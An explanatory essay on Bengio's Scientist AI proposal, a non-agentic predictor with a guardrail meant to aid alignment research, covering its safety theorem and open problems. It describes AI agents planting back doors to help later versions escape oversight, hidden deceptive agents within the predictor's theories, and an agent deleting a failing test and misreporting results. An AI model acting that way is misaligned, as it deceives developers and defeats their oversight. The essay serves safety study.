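# Using a trustworthy AI predictor to advance alignment research and design safe agents

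## The proposal: a predictor first, agents later

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Much of it concerns agents, which are systems that select actions to achieve goals, such as a program that writes, tests and installs software on its own. Some researchers propose first building a predictor, an AI system that takes a question and its context, returns a probability, and does nothing else. People would then ask the predictor questions about alignment, such as whether a training method is likely to work or how an agent would behave if someone built it, and use the answers to design safer agents.

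The best-developed version of this idea is the Scientist AI, developed by a group around the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic donors, according to Be Giant's article *How to keep AI in check* (November 2026). Two papers contain most of the proposal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains the motives and the research plan without equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical case for the predictor on its own.

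The proposal responds to a worry about how companies train today's systems. A language model first learns to continue human text, and then reinforcement learning (training by reward) pushes it toward responses that people rate highly. Bengio's group argues that both stages can give the model goals that nobody specified. Imitation may carry over human drives such as self-preservation, and reward may favor answers that please the evaluator, whether or not they are true. In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio conceded that he could not be sure the current approach would fail, but he argued that even a 1% chance of a very bad outcome is too high and that a system without hidden goals would be a better foundation.

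### Probabilities and agents

The Scientist AI is based on Bayesian reasoning, a rule for updating probabilities in light of evidence. The rule starts with a prior, the probabilities of statements before a given body of evidence comes in, and produces a posterior, their probabilities afterwards.

Suppose that 10% of the agents produced by a certain training method have a hidden flaw, and that an audit raises an alarm for 80% of flawed agents and 20% of sound ones. Out of 100 agents, the audit would flag 8 of the 10 flawed ones and 18 of the 90 sound ones. Since 8 of the 26 flagged agents are flawed, an alarm raises the probability of a flaw from a prior of 10% to a posterior of 31%. A second alarm, from an audit whose errors are independent of the first, would raise it to 64%. With a prior of 1%, the first alarm would raise the probability only to about 4%, so the choice of prior matters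 a good deal when evidence is thin.

A predictor is calibrated if 31% of the statements to which it gives a probability of 31% turn out to be true, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is necessary for trust, but it does not make a predictor useful. A predictor that gave "10%" for every agent in the example would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone choose between them.

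Bengio and colleagues (2025) divide agency into three components, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. They note that a person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others, such as a chess program's preference for winning. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. They claim that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so a designer could keep the intelligence and reduce the other two. The Scientist AI's only action would be to output a probability, and its training should leave it with no preference about what happens next. It could still predict what agents do without being an agent itself.

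### The design in outline

The 2025 version has two parts. The first is a world model, which generates cause-and-effect explanations of the observed data, called theories, in natural or formal language. Each theory's weight is its posterior probability, which depends on how well the theory predicts the data and on a prior that favors short theories. Every extra bit of length halves the prior, so a theory ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the weight.

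The second part is an inference machine, a neural network that answers questions by averaging over the theories. If two theories explain the data equally well, and one gives a proposed action a 90% chance of doing harm while the other gives it none, the average is 45%. A system that used only the second theory would report no danger. Nobody can list every possible theory, so the network has to approximate this average, which it could learn to do partly from synthetic examples from the world model.

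In the 2026 version, Bengio and colleagues describe a pipeline with three stages, starting with the data. Most text is evidence only that somebody claimed something. A preparation step, which they call contextualization, would therefore change "the Earth is flat" on a web page to "someone claimed that the Earth is flat", with the source and date attached. Only measurements, executed computations, proofs, and hypotheses whose truth is unknown would be written as plain factual statements. Whenever a claim appears in training, the system must also estimate the probability that it is true, because its truth is one possible explanation of why somebody made it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a better explanation for the flat Earth claim is that some people form a group with a shared false belief. The aim is to let users ask whether something is true, whereas an ordinary language model offers only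 what a person would be likely to say.

The predictor can answer a question directly, in one pass through the network, or it can work through intermediate statements proposed by a component called the Explainer and average over them. If the question is whether a mathematical conjecture holds, an intermediate statement might be a sketch of a proof, and a good sketch can justify more confidence than a first guess.

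In the last stage, deployment, a scaffold of ordinary code that people can inspect calls the predictor and controls how its answers are used. The scaffold includes a guardrail, a check that blocks an answer or action when the predicted risk of harm is too high. The guardrail compares the probability of a specified harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer. It measures the difference in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If releasing an answer raised the probability of the harm from 0.1% to 0.3%, the log-odds would rise by about 1.1, and a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would block the answer. The designers have to choose both the harm and the threshold.

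Any pursuit of goals is meant to happen in this outer code, where auditors can see it. The 2026 safety theorem covers the predictor behind its guardrail and depends on several conditions. The main one is that training never favors a predictor because of the effects its answers would have in the world.

### Three uses

The first intended use is ordinary science. The system would consider several competing theories and propose the experiments most likely to tell them apart. People would run the experiments and add the results to the data, and the cycle would repeat. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that none of this needs an agent, since choosing an informative experiment only requires calculating how much each possible result would reduce uncertainty.

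The second is to guard other AI systems. *AI Safety* (September 2026), which places the Scientist AI within a wider set of safety controls, gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Before the patch is installed, the predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms and how uncertain they are. To handle vague instructions, the 2025 paper suggests having the predictor consider several plausible readings of a safety rule. The guardrail could then reject an action that breaks any one of them.

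The third use is as a research tool for building more capable AI, up to superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence), with less risk than if agents did the work. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) still lists AI safety, along with medicine, climate change and cybersecurity, as a field where the system should help researchers form and weigh hypotheses.

### Asking whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible

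The third use takes up less space in the 2025 paper than the other two, although the idea of designing agents with a predictor's help depends on it. In section 3.8.3, Bengio and colleagues want the Scientist AI to help human scientists find out whether it is possible to design an assuredly safe superintelligent agent, or whether fundamental obstacles rule it out, especially as computing power grows. If it is possible, they want the Scientist AI to help work out how to do it.

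The problem splits into further questions. Could anyone have hard assurances about such an agent, or only probabilistic ones? Are there experiments that would separate the competing hypotheses? If some uncertainty remains, is there a path of research with strong assurance at each step, so that nobody learns that a step is catastrophic by taking it? Any proposed design would also need serious red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to break it, including tests of how it would hold up as systems become more intelligent. The answer to the first question may be no, which would be a strong reason not to build such agents.

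The proposal uses a predictor for research that capable agents could do themselves, because those agents may not be trustworthy (section 3.8.3). An untrusted agent that helps design a future superintelligence may fool its users into building something that advances the agent's own goals, for example by proposing code with a back door that they cannot detect. Bengio also told 80,000 Hours that AI systems doing AI research could plant back doors that help later versions of themselves escape human control. A predictor with no stake in the outcome would have no motive to do so.

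This argument is good on sabotage but weaker on error, because a predictor that is honest by Bengio and colleagues' 2026 definition can still be wrong if it has thin data, a bad prior or too little computing power. A predictor can score a plan for a new agent, but a person or program has to write the plan. LawZero's research page describes an idea generator that could in principle do this, with a neutral estimator checking its output. But if the generator were an untrusted agent, back doors would again be a risk, and the predictor would have to catch what human reviewers miss. Section 3.8.3 contains no sample questions and no procedure for turning probabilities into a finished design.

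The paper's reason for wanting a superintelligent agent at all is that a safe one may be necessary to defend people against a rogue one, which could appear if hostile actors turned a predictor into a dangerous agent. The paper argues that regulations and treaties can make that less likely but cannot rule it out.

### Earlier work on oracle AI

The idea of an oracle, a machine that only answers questions, is older than LawZero. The 2025 and 2026 papers both cite *Thinking Inside the Box*, a 2012 article by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom about how to control and use one. According to Bengio and colleagues in 2026, this line of work assumed a fully formed superintelligence and looked for ways to contain it. They propose to intervene earlier, by training the system inside the box so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences at all.

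The 2025 paper lists some old difficulties that still apply. An oracle's answers change the world because people act on them. An oracle that maximized its long-run accuracy could score well by making the world more predictable. A forecast can also bring about what it predicts. If a published election forecast sways voters, more than one forecast might come true once published, and something has to determine which one the system gives. The paper proposes asking such questions about a hypothetical world in which the answer has no influence, and using a second copy of the system to judge whether releasing the answer would do harm.

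### What exists by late 2026

The Scientist AI is still mostly a specification. According to Be Giant, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' agents. On July 27, 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker Nvidia to train and evaluate core components at scale. On September 16, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million to its development.

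The proof shows that if certain assumptions about training hold, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor stays below a certain bound. Bengio and colleagues argue that the bound is small but have not established this for any specific scenario. They specify contextualization only as a list of requirements, with no finished algorithm, and leave empirical tests of their assumptions to future work. The existing measurements come from much smaller systems. Researchers have used neural networks to sample theories roughly in proportion to their posterior probability, but as of the 2025 paper they had done so only for short theories in particular domains.

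There are also two ways to build a guardrail. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues planned to fine-tune an existing language model in the short term and to train a full Scientist AI from scratch in the long term, because a model that began by imitating people may keep some of their drives. If the 2027 guardrail is a fine-tuned language model, its success will provide little evidence about the predictor that the theorem describes.

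In this proposal, agents come last. As early as April 2025, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) suggested that a path to safe agents might begin with non-agentic AI. A year later, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he had stressed the non-agentic part too much in his presentations, and that the next step after the guardrail was an agent built on the same principles.

### The premises of the plan

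The plan for getting from a predictor to a safe agent requires all of the following claims to be true. The 2026 theorem bears on only part of the first.

1. People can trust the predictor's answers. The answers have to follow from the evidence and the prior, whatever they would bring about, and they have to be accurate enough to act on.

2. The open questions of alignment are of a kind that a predictor can answer. Whether a given agent would resist being switched off is a question about the world. What the agent ought to value may not be.

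3. The predictor can foresee the behavior of agents that nobody has built yet, including agents more capable than any in its data.

4. Its estimates survive search. A developer who scores thousands of designs and keeps the one that looks safest may be selecting for the predictor's mistakes.

5. Developers can establish that the predictor deserves trust without relying on its own word for it.

6. Developers can give a successor, meaning an agent or a later predictor that they design with the current predictor's help, a good objective.

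7. The plan does more good than harm, even though knowledge about building agents can also make them more powerful, and it beats its rivals, among them the plan to hand alignment research to AI agents.

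## What it takes to trust a predictor's answers

The plan starts with people acting on a predictor's probabilities, so its first premise is that those probabilities deserve trust. Discussions of AI often conflate accuracy, calibration, honesty, and having no stake in outcomes, but a predictor can have some of these properties and lack others. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue separately that the predictor will be accurate and that it will be safe, and their theorem is part of the safety argument.

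### Four properties that come apart

Accuracy is closeness to the truth. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better.

Suppose that developers have 1,000 candidate designs for an agent, and that 20 of them (2%) would sabotage their own monitoring. A predictor that answers "2%" for every design is calibrated but uninformative, and its Brier score is 0.0196. A second predictor assigns a probability of 60% to 25 designs, including 15 that would sabotage their monitoring, and 0.5% to the other 975, which include the remaining 5. It is also calibrated, but it has a better Brier score, about 0.011, and developers who discard the 25 flagged designs remove 15 of the 20 that would sabotage their monitoring.

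Good overall calibration can also hide large errors on a few important questions. Suppose a predictor gives a 1% probability to each of 100,000 statements. For 99,900 of them, the true rate is 1%, and 999 turn out true. The other 100 are about whether a new kind of agent will deceive its developers. Their true rate is 50%, and 50 turn out true. An auditor who checks all the answers together expects about 1,000 true statements and finds 1,049. Chance alone typically moves such a count by about 30, so the auditor has little reason for alarm, even though the predictor's probabilities for the statements about deception are too low by a factor of 50.

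The auditor could find the problem by checking the 100 questions separately, but only once somebody knows the answers. There may be few resolved cases for a new kind of agent, and there will be none for questions about an agent's intentions, thoughts and beliefs, which Bengio and colleagues class as unobservable.

They call a predictor honest if it is calibrated, fair and non-strategic, meaning that its answers depend on its prior, its data and the class of theories it considers, and not on the effects the answers would have. An honest predictor can still be wrong, and a statement can be right without being honest in this sense. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives the example of a language model that tells a user "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar. If the meeting happens to be at three, the statement is accurate, but the model had no basis for it. The article argues that training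 on human approval systematically produces such assertions because it rewards politeness to the user whether or not the claim is true.

A predictor can be accurate and still have a stake in outcomes. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. His forecast is accurate, but he made it come true. A predictor that answered every question with the same number would have no stake in outcomes, and Bengio and colleagues note that it would satisfy their formal definition of disinterest. Disinterest is therefore useful only in a predictor that is also accurate.

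### Turning text into evidence

The argument for accuracy begins with contextualization, which records most text as something that somebody claimed. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Scientist AI* that this protects the predictor from treating a claim as true just because it is often repeated. If the internet filled with flat-Earth text, an ordinary language model would become more likely to say that the Earth is flat, while the predictor should mainly learn more about the people who say so.

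Outside mathematics and measurement, almost every record is now about what people said, so the predictor could become very good at predicting what people say with little training in judging whether it is true. To address this, the predictor must also estimate whether each claim is true, with "X is true" as a possible hidden cause of "someone wrote X".

Suppose a compound has a 30% prior probability of being toxic, and a careful laboratory would report toxicity 90% of the time if the compound were toxic and 20% of the time if it were not. A report of toxicity from the laboratory raises the probability to 66%. If the report came instead from a rival manufacturer, which would report toxicity 80% of the time if the compound were toxic and 70% of the time if it were not, the probability would rise only to 33%. The predictor learns how far to trust each source by finding the estimates that best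 explain all the records together.

Bengio and colleagues expect factual explanations to win out over imitation because they are more compact. If the compound is toxic, that one fact helps explain laboratory reports, lawsuits and warnings in several languages, which would otherwise need separate explanations. They present this as an assumption to test. A second assumption is that words keep their meaning, so that the hidden variable labeled "the compound is toxic" tracks toxicity. It might instead come to track whether most experts would call the compound toxic.

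The second assumption seems to me the more fragile of the two

 

because the two readings differ only where experts are mistaken, and those are the questions on which a predictor could add most. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a recorded talk, named this problem when a listener asked which part of the program might prove hardest. He had arguments that the meanings should not drift, but he could not completely rule it out. The 2026 paper suggests testing pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about a claim, along with paraphrases, translations and contradictions. A good test would also include topics on which expert opinion turned out to be wrong, with the correction left out of the training data.

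Critics have also doubted that a system that never acts can learn what causes what. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post that predates the 2026 theorem, argues that nobody can deduce the correct causal model from correlations without taking actions or making causal assumptions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, since causes generally precede effects and people are usually right when they use causal language. Bengio and colleagues build the first of these assumptions into their formal model, and their data would include the results of experiments that people have run. They accept that some causal models will remain impossible to tell apart. In that case, according to Fornasiere and colleagues, the system averages over the competing theories and does not seek an experiment to decide between them. The objection therefore casts more doubt on the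 predictor's usefulness than on its honesty. For example, it might answer "50%" to a question about a new training method that an afternoon of experiments could resolve.

### Keeping consequences out of training

Consequence-invariance is the rule that nothing in a predictor's training may reward or penalize it for the effects of its answers. The rule covers the training objective, the updates to the network, and the choice among saved versions.

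This rule forbids some practices that look harmless. For example, a company might release two versions of a predictor, wait a year, and keep the one whose forecasts came true more often. That would favor a version whose answers nudged events toward its own forecasts, so the company would be selecting for influence without meaning to. The company may add the year's events to the data for a later training run, but it may not use them to choose between versions. The rule applies to business decisions as well as code, so the company also may not keep a version because customers liked it best.

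The predictor may still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Training can penalize it for forecasting an accident badly, but not for causing one.

Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. Their version swaps two possible futures that the prior treats as equally likely and leaves the past unchanged. A training process is consequence-invariant if it treats every predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. An objective that gave a predictor a better score for bringing about the first future would fail this condition, because the swap would reverse the score. The Bayesian posterior meets the condition because it depends only on the prior and past data, which the swap doesn't change.

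One example in the paper is a number that starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step, with the predictor's published probability influencing the direction. Up and down are mirror images, so a consequence-invariant predictor cannot steer the number toward 5 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally hard toward −5. It could steer toward 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the paper does not analyze. The paper also acknowledges that consequence invariance is hard to verify from a system's outputs.

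On LessWrong, a critic of the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues argued that it distinguishes too sharply between agents and other systems. The critic said that a program that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player once somebody labels its outputs "moves", and that a powerful predictor would probably form hypotheses about itself. A defender replied that the training signal matters more than the label. In the defender's view, a competent system trained for years on a company's stock price is almost certain to be a powerful agent, while one scored only on its immediate outputs is much less likely to be. The critic accepted that there is a spectrum and that the proposal is a step in a good direction. Another commenter warned that if training without outcomes is a slower way to reach a given ability, developers will need more computing power, which may itself bring more agency.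 Working out the net effect would probably take experiments.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

Even with the reward for influence removed, a dangerous predictor could still arise by accident. The theorem addresses that possibility for a harm that the designers specify, such as the system's escape from human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail, instead of a system that never answers, would raise the log-odds of that harm under the posterior by more than a chosen limit.

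Training involves chance, because the network starts with random weights and sees the data in random order, so the same procedure can produce many different predictors. The loss measures how far a predictor is from the posterior. It is zero only when the two agree on every question. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into narrow bands of nearly equal loss and prove that

ν_t(dangerous) ≤ C_bad · R_shell

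The symbols have the following meanings:

- ν_t(dangerous) is the probability that the predictor is dangerous after t steps of training.
- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, when the weights are still random.
- C_bad is a cap on how many times larger training can make that fraction within a band.

The proof averages over the bands. After t steps, the predictor is in one of them. Within each band, the chance that it is dangerous is at most C_bad times the original fraction, which is at most R_shell. The overall chance is a weighted average of the chances in each band, so it is at most C_bad times R_shell.

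The bands are needed because training is meant to move predictors from high loss to low loss. The theorem allows any amount of that movement and limits only what happens among predictors that match the posterior equally well. How much assurance it provides depends on the sizes of R_shell and C_bad. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If R_shell were one in a thousand, with the same C_bad, the bound would be 1 and the theorem would provide no assurance.

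### Are the two factors small?

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a predictor guards a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 initially healthy users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 safety-critical turns with each of them, for a total of 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1% of the predictors in a band would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be 0.01 to the power 10,000, or 10^−20,000. Bengio gave a similar example in his 2025 talk, in which a Go player who picks moves at random, with a 1% chance of a good one each time, has about a 10^−200 chance of playing 100 good moves in a row.

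Bengio and colleagues add that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. The caveat about independence matters because neural networks generalize and their errors tend to come in groups. Suppose that 1% of the predictors in a band shared one misconception, that slowly making a user dependent on a chatbot is harmless. Each could make all 10,000 errors at once, and the dangerous fraction would be 1%. The theorem would still hold, but the bound would be useless. An appendix to the paper acknowledges more generally that the rarity argument can fail if harmful errors line up with directions in which networks can vary widely with little increase in loss.

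The proposal's defense against a misconception of this kind is that it should conflict with other things the predictor has learned, since its paraphrases, implications and contradictions all affect the loss. The proposal also requires training to give substantial weight to questions about safety. These measures should make broad misconceptions rarer, but how much rarer is an empirical question.

The argument about C_bad is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing toward dangerous predictors, so it could favor them only through accidental correlations with something it does respond to. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the resulting protection covers anything a randomly initialized network could do only by extraordinary luck. The comparison to a random network holds only if both factors are small.

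According to the paper, neither factor can be computed directly in practice. It proposes training many predictors, grouping them by loss, and searching each group for dangerous ones. The search could refute the claim that R_shell is small if it found many, but it could not establish the claim even if it found none. To show by random sampling, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one predictor in a billion is dangerous, a laboratory would need about three billion independent samples with no dangerous ones among them. The samples would also have to come from bands of low loss, and a network with random weights almost never has such low loss. The paper mentions sampling methods from statistical physics that may help, but for now the case for small values rests on structural arguments.

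### What the argument assumes and leaves out

The paper uses "theorem" and "proposition" only for results that follow from its definitions and requirements, and labels the rest as claims, arguments and assumptions.

| Claim | Status in the 2026 paper |
|---|---|
| The Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad · R_shell | Proved, given that a finite C_bad exists |
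| With enough training, answers approach the posterior on the questions people ask | Assumed |
| Factual explanations win out over imitation | Assumed, with an informal argument |
| C_bad and R_shell are small | Argued informally, without measurements |
| The guardrail would keep total risk low if the predictor matched the posterior | Assumed, and in need of checking for each harm |

Most of the case for accuracy depends on the assumption that answers approach the posterior. The proof that unjustified confidence becomes rare as training continues also assumes this convergence. The result covers only typical questions, so a predictor could remain overconfident on a few unusual ones, as in the example of the 100 questions about deception.

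The assumption about the guardrail is needed because small risks can add up. If a system released 1,000 answers, each of which raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, and the effects were additive, the total increase of 10 would take the probability from one in a million to about 2%, even though no single answer came near a threshold of 1. The authors suggest giving the system a fixed risk budget to spread over its answers, and leave the details to future work.

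Readers who doubt that C_bad is small can use a simpler result in an appendix that does not involve C_bad. With unlimited computing power, the predictor reaches the posterior, and the system is safe if the guardrail is adequate for the posterior. This result does not apply during training or to networks that stop short of the limit, which includes every real network.

The safety argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor. It leaves out deliberate misuse, errors caused by too little data or computing power, groups of predictors that interact, and agents that people build on top of the predictor. LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and gives no absolute guarantee.

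The guardrail is still meant to provide some defense against misuse. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, then a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to a harm on the designers' list, so the system declines to answer. But an operator who controls the scaffold could switch this check off.

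For alignment research, mistakes are probably the most serious problem that a predictor's honesty doesn't rule out, because a developer who relies on sincere but mistaken advice can still build a flawed agent.

### Answers that influence what they predict

When forecasts are self-fulfilling, several different answers can each be accurate if published. Suppose people ask a system for the probability of a bank run. If it publishes 3%, depositors stay calm and 3% is correct. If it publishes 90%, they rush to withdraw their money, which makes 90% correct.

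In other cases, any answer the predictor publishes would be wrong because people react to it. For example, if drivers avoid a road whenever the published chance of a traffic jam is 50% or more, the true chance might be 20% after a forecast of at least 50% and 80% after a lower one.

Bengio and colleagues handle this by separating the prediction from the decision to publish. The predictor answers hypothetical questions of the form "if the system published 3%, how likely would a bank run be?" Each such question has a single posterior probability, so the predictor has no choice to make. The scaffold then looks for an answer that matches the probability predicted if that answer is published. If there are several, it picks one by explicit rules that people can audit, such as taking the answer with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If there are none, it picks the answer that comes closest to matching.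 In the traffic example that would be 50%, which is still 30 points off.

This makes the steering visible but does not remove it. A scaffold that publishes 3% because a bank run would be harmful is still choosing between two futures. Fornasiere and colleagues suggested a more neutral rule, such as picking the answer that commits least about the future. Most people would prefer the safer answer in the bank example, but developers who write such rules are making policy, and the choice would be contentious for forecasts about elections or arms races.

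The method also requires the hypothetical answers to be correct, and Fornasiere and colleagues call ensuring this an open problem. Before its release, a predictor has no data on how people respond to its forecasts. The 2026 paper suggests creating small artificial situations where published predictions affect outcomes, then adding the results to the training data. Silence can also affect outcomes, since depositors may take a refusal to comment on a bank as a bad sign. The guardrail assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious option, and the authors say that exceptions need separate analysis.

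### Knowledge the predictor does not report

A network may learn information during training that its answers do not reveal. For example, a network that predicts what a security camera will record might internally track that an agent has tampered with the camera, but still answer "Is the building secure?" as a person watching the footage would. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge.

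The 2026 design partly addresses this problem. Its hidden variables are sentences in ordinary language, so people can ask about them directly, using the form reserved for facts. When the predictor reasons through intermediate statements, those statements determine the final probability, and training penalizes chains whose probabilities are inconsistent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network could still hold information that no sentence expresses. They argue that this hidden knowledge is dangerous only if it leads to coordinated errors on safety questions, and that the theorem covers such errors whatever their cause. The strength of this argument depends on how strong the case is that C_bad and R_shell are small.

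In his talk, Bengio instead treated the predictor as a classifier that outputs true, false or unknown. He argued that, with enough data and computing power, people can believe its confident answers of true or false, though it may fail to report something it has learned. The argument extends to uncertain events through statements about their probabilities. For example, it is uncertain whether an agent will cause harm next year, but the statement that the posterior probability of that harm lies between 90% and 95% is either true or false, and a good enough predictor could work out which.

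Under the paper's definition of caution, with a tolerance of 0.1, a predictor fails on a question if it gives a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. The share of such failures should shrink toward zero as training continues, but how fast is unknown. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that neural networks will always make mistakes. He wants the system to estimate how reliable each of its answers is and to reject questions on which it is unreliable.

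An answer of "unknown" is tolerable for a guardrail, because the system can refuse to act, but it is a bigger problem for research. In the worst case Bengio described, the predictor would confirm only what people would themselves say can be deduced. Such a predictor would be safe to consult about a new alignment method, but it would add little to what researchers could establish without it.

### Hidden agents among the hypotheses

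The posterior is an average over theories, some of which contain agents. Most of these theories are unobjectionable, since a good theory of politics, for example, has to include politicians. A theory is worrying if it includes a strategic agent that produced the data, behaved normally during the period the data cover, and will deceive people when the stakes are high enough. Such a theory would fit the existing evidence as well as one without deception, so even a perfect approximation of the posterior would give it some weight.

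The prior halves a theory's weight for each extra bit of length. If two theories fit the data equally well, more data doesn't change the ratio of their weights. A hidden-agent theory 20 bits longer than an honest theory that fits equally well would have about a millionth of the honest theory's weight, which is negligible for most purposes. If it were only 3 bits longer, it would have an eighth of the weight, and would make up 11% of the average if there were no other theories.

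Bengio and colleagues give three replies. They expect mechanisms that can sustain a difficult, harmful plan to take up a small part of the space of theories under a broad and neutral prior. If one did come to dominate, people could discover it by asking the predictor to explain its data. And a theory that includes a malicious agent should also predict the harm the agent does, which would raise the estimated risk and make the guardrail stricter. A theory with a weight of 11% that predicted disaster with certainty would add 11 percentage points to the estimate, more than enough to block an answer.

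The third reply works for theories that describe an agent and its effects. It works less well for a theory whose predictions are themselves the agent's choices, because such a theory could predict no harm, even in answer to the guardrail's own questions. The second reply has a similar gap, since a theory with modest weight could tip a close decision without dominating the explanations. That leaves the first reply, which depends on how many extra bits such a theory would need. The authors' intuition is that the number is large, but they do not calculate it for any realistic prior.

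## Empirical and normative questions about alignment

The plan's second premise is that a predictor can answer the open questions of alignment. It is well suited to some of them. For example, anyone with enough computing power can find out whether a training method lowers the rate at which agents lie on a given test. But evidence may be unable to answer other questions, such as how much risk the public should bear for a useful agent.

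### Four kinds of question

Most questions in alignment research belong to one of four kinds or combine several of them.

| Kind | Example | What makes an answer true | How people can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Will method M halve the rate of deception on test T? | What happens when someone trains agents with and without M | Run the experiment, more than once to allow for chance |
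| Mathematical | Does this proof hold? | Whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions | Go through each step, by hand or with a proof-checking program |
| Conceptual | Does T measure deception? | What people mean by "deception", together with facts about T | Agree on a definition and compare T's results with clear cases |
| Normative | Which harms are acceptable? | Philosophers disagree, and some think nothing does | No measurement can; people can argue, vote or legislate |

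A probability means something different in each row. For an empirical question, it summarizes incomplete evidence, and later results can show whether such probabilities were calibrated. For a mathematical question, the ideal posterior would be 1 for anything provable and 0 for anything refutable, so an answer of 70% reflects limited computing power.

A single result can involve mathematical, empirical and normative questions. In the 2026 safety theorem, the inequality is mathematical. Whether its two factors are small is an empirical question, and which harm it should cover is a normative one.

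### One question taken apart

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether method M makes its agents honest enough to release. Agents trained without M make false statements 20% of the time on the laboratory's test, T.

The empirical question is whether M would cut that rate to 10% or less. If the predictor assigns this a 90% probability, the laboratory learns something useful before it pays for any training, and it can check the prediction afterwards.

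Whether T has enough prompts to show the improvement is a mathematical question, which a statistician can answer without a predictor. With 50 prompts for each group of agents, the difference between the two rates would typically vary by about 7 points by chance, so a drop of 10 points would be weak evidence of improvement. With 500 prompts, it would vary by about 2 points.

The conceptual part is whether to count only false statements as deception. An agent that deletes a failing software test and then reports that all remaining tests pass has told the truth but still deceived its user. Suppose that M cuts false statements from 20% to 10% but raises misleading true ones from 5% to 12%. M then halves deception if the word covers only false statements, but reduces it only from 25% to 22% if the word also covers misleading true ones.

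This ambiguity can make a probability hard to interpret. Suppose that the predictor gives a 90% probability that M will halve false statements, almost no probability that it will halve the total, and a 70% probability that the person asking means only false statements. Its answer to "Will M halve deception?" would be 63%. Most of the doubt in that answer is about what "deception" means, though a reader could mistake it for doubt about M. Even many experiments showing that M halves false statements could not raise the answer above 70%, whereas asking two separate questions would clear up the confusion. Bengio and colleagues want ambiguity to appear as uncertainty because the alternative is a predictor that confidently picks the wrong reading. Researchers would still have to notice the ambiguity and reword the question.

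The normative part is whether a rate of 10% is low enough. The predictor could estimate how many users the agent would mislead, how much money they would lose, how many other users would benefit, and what share of users would accept the tradeoff. These estimates don't determine whether the laboratory should release the agent. Somebody has to decide what counts as "enough" in the original question, and a laboratory that put that question to the predictor unchanged could mistake the answer for an empirical finding.

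### Moral claims as records of what people said

Contextualization also applies to moral claims. The data would record only that a certain person said "torture is wrong", and whether they said it is a factual question under any view of ethics. Bengio and colleagues treat "Red is the best color" the same way. They add that if moral claims have definite truth values, the predictor, like human scientists, is not guaranteed to converge to the moral truth.

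They argue that this approach avoids controversial philosophical commitments. That is true of the records themselves, but the design also requires a hidden variable for the truth of each claim that somebody makes. Someone therefore has to decide whether "torture is wrong" has a truth value or, like the sentence about red, expresses a preference. If the designers give it a truth variable, no measurement will determine its value. People might write what they do about torture because they perceive a moral fact, or only because of upbringing and evolution. Both explanations could fit the same texts, so the answer would depend heavily on the prior.

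Researchers can often replace a normative question with an empirical one, such as what share of Canadian adults would accept a given risk after hearing the arguments on both sides. The predictor could be well calibrated on such questions. But a developer who treats the answer as permission to take the risk assumes that informed majority opinion settles whether the risk is acceptable, which is itself a normative position. Inferring what people want in enough detail to guide an agent raises further problems.

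### Choosing which harm to prevent

Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of the guardrail's harmful event, H, to people because it is a normative decision. One of their examples is escape from human oversight, defined as actions that meaningfully reduce people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut down the system. Another is a concentration of economic, computing or political resources in a single actor beyond a specified threshold. Designers would have to decide what counts as a meaningful reduction and where to set the threshold. The predictor can help a little by accounting for several interpretations of H, as it would for a vague safety rule.

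Even measuring risk requires choosing a unit. The guardrail measures increases in log-odds, so it treats a rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000 the same as a rise from 10% to 25%, because both triple the odds. But the first adds 2 chances in 100,000 and the second adds 15 in 100, so a designer who cares about the expected number of victims would want to treat them very differently.

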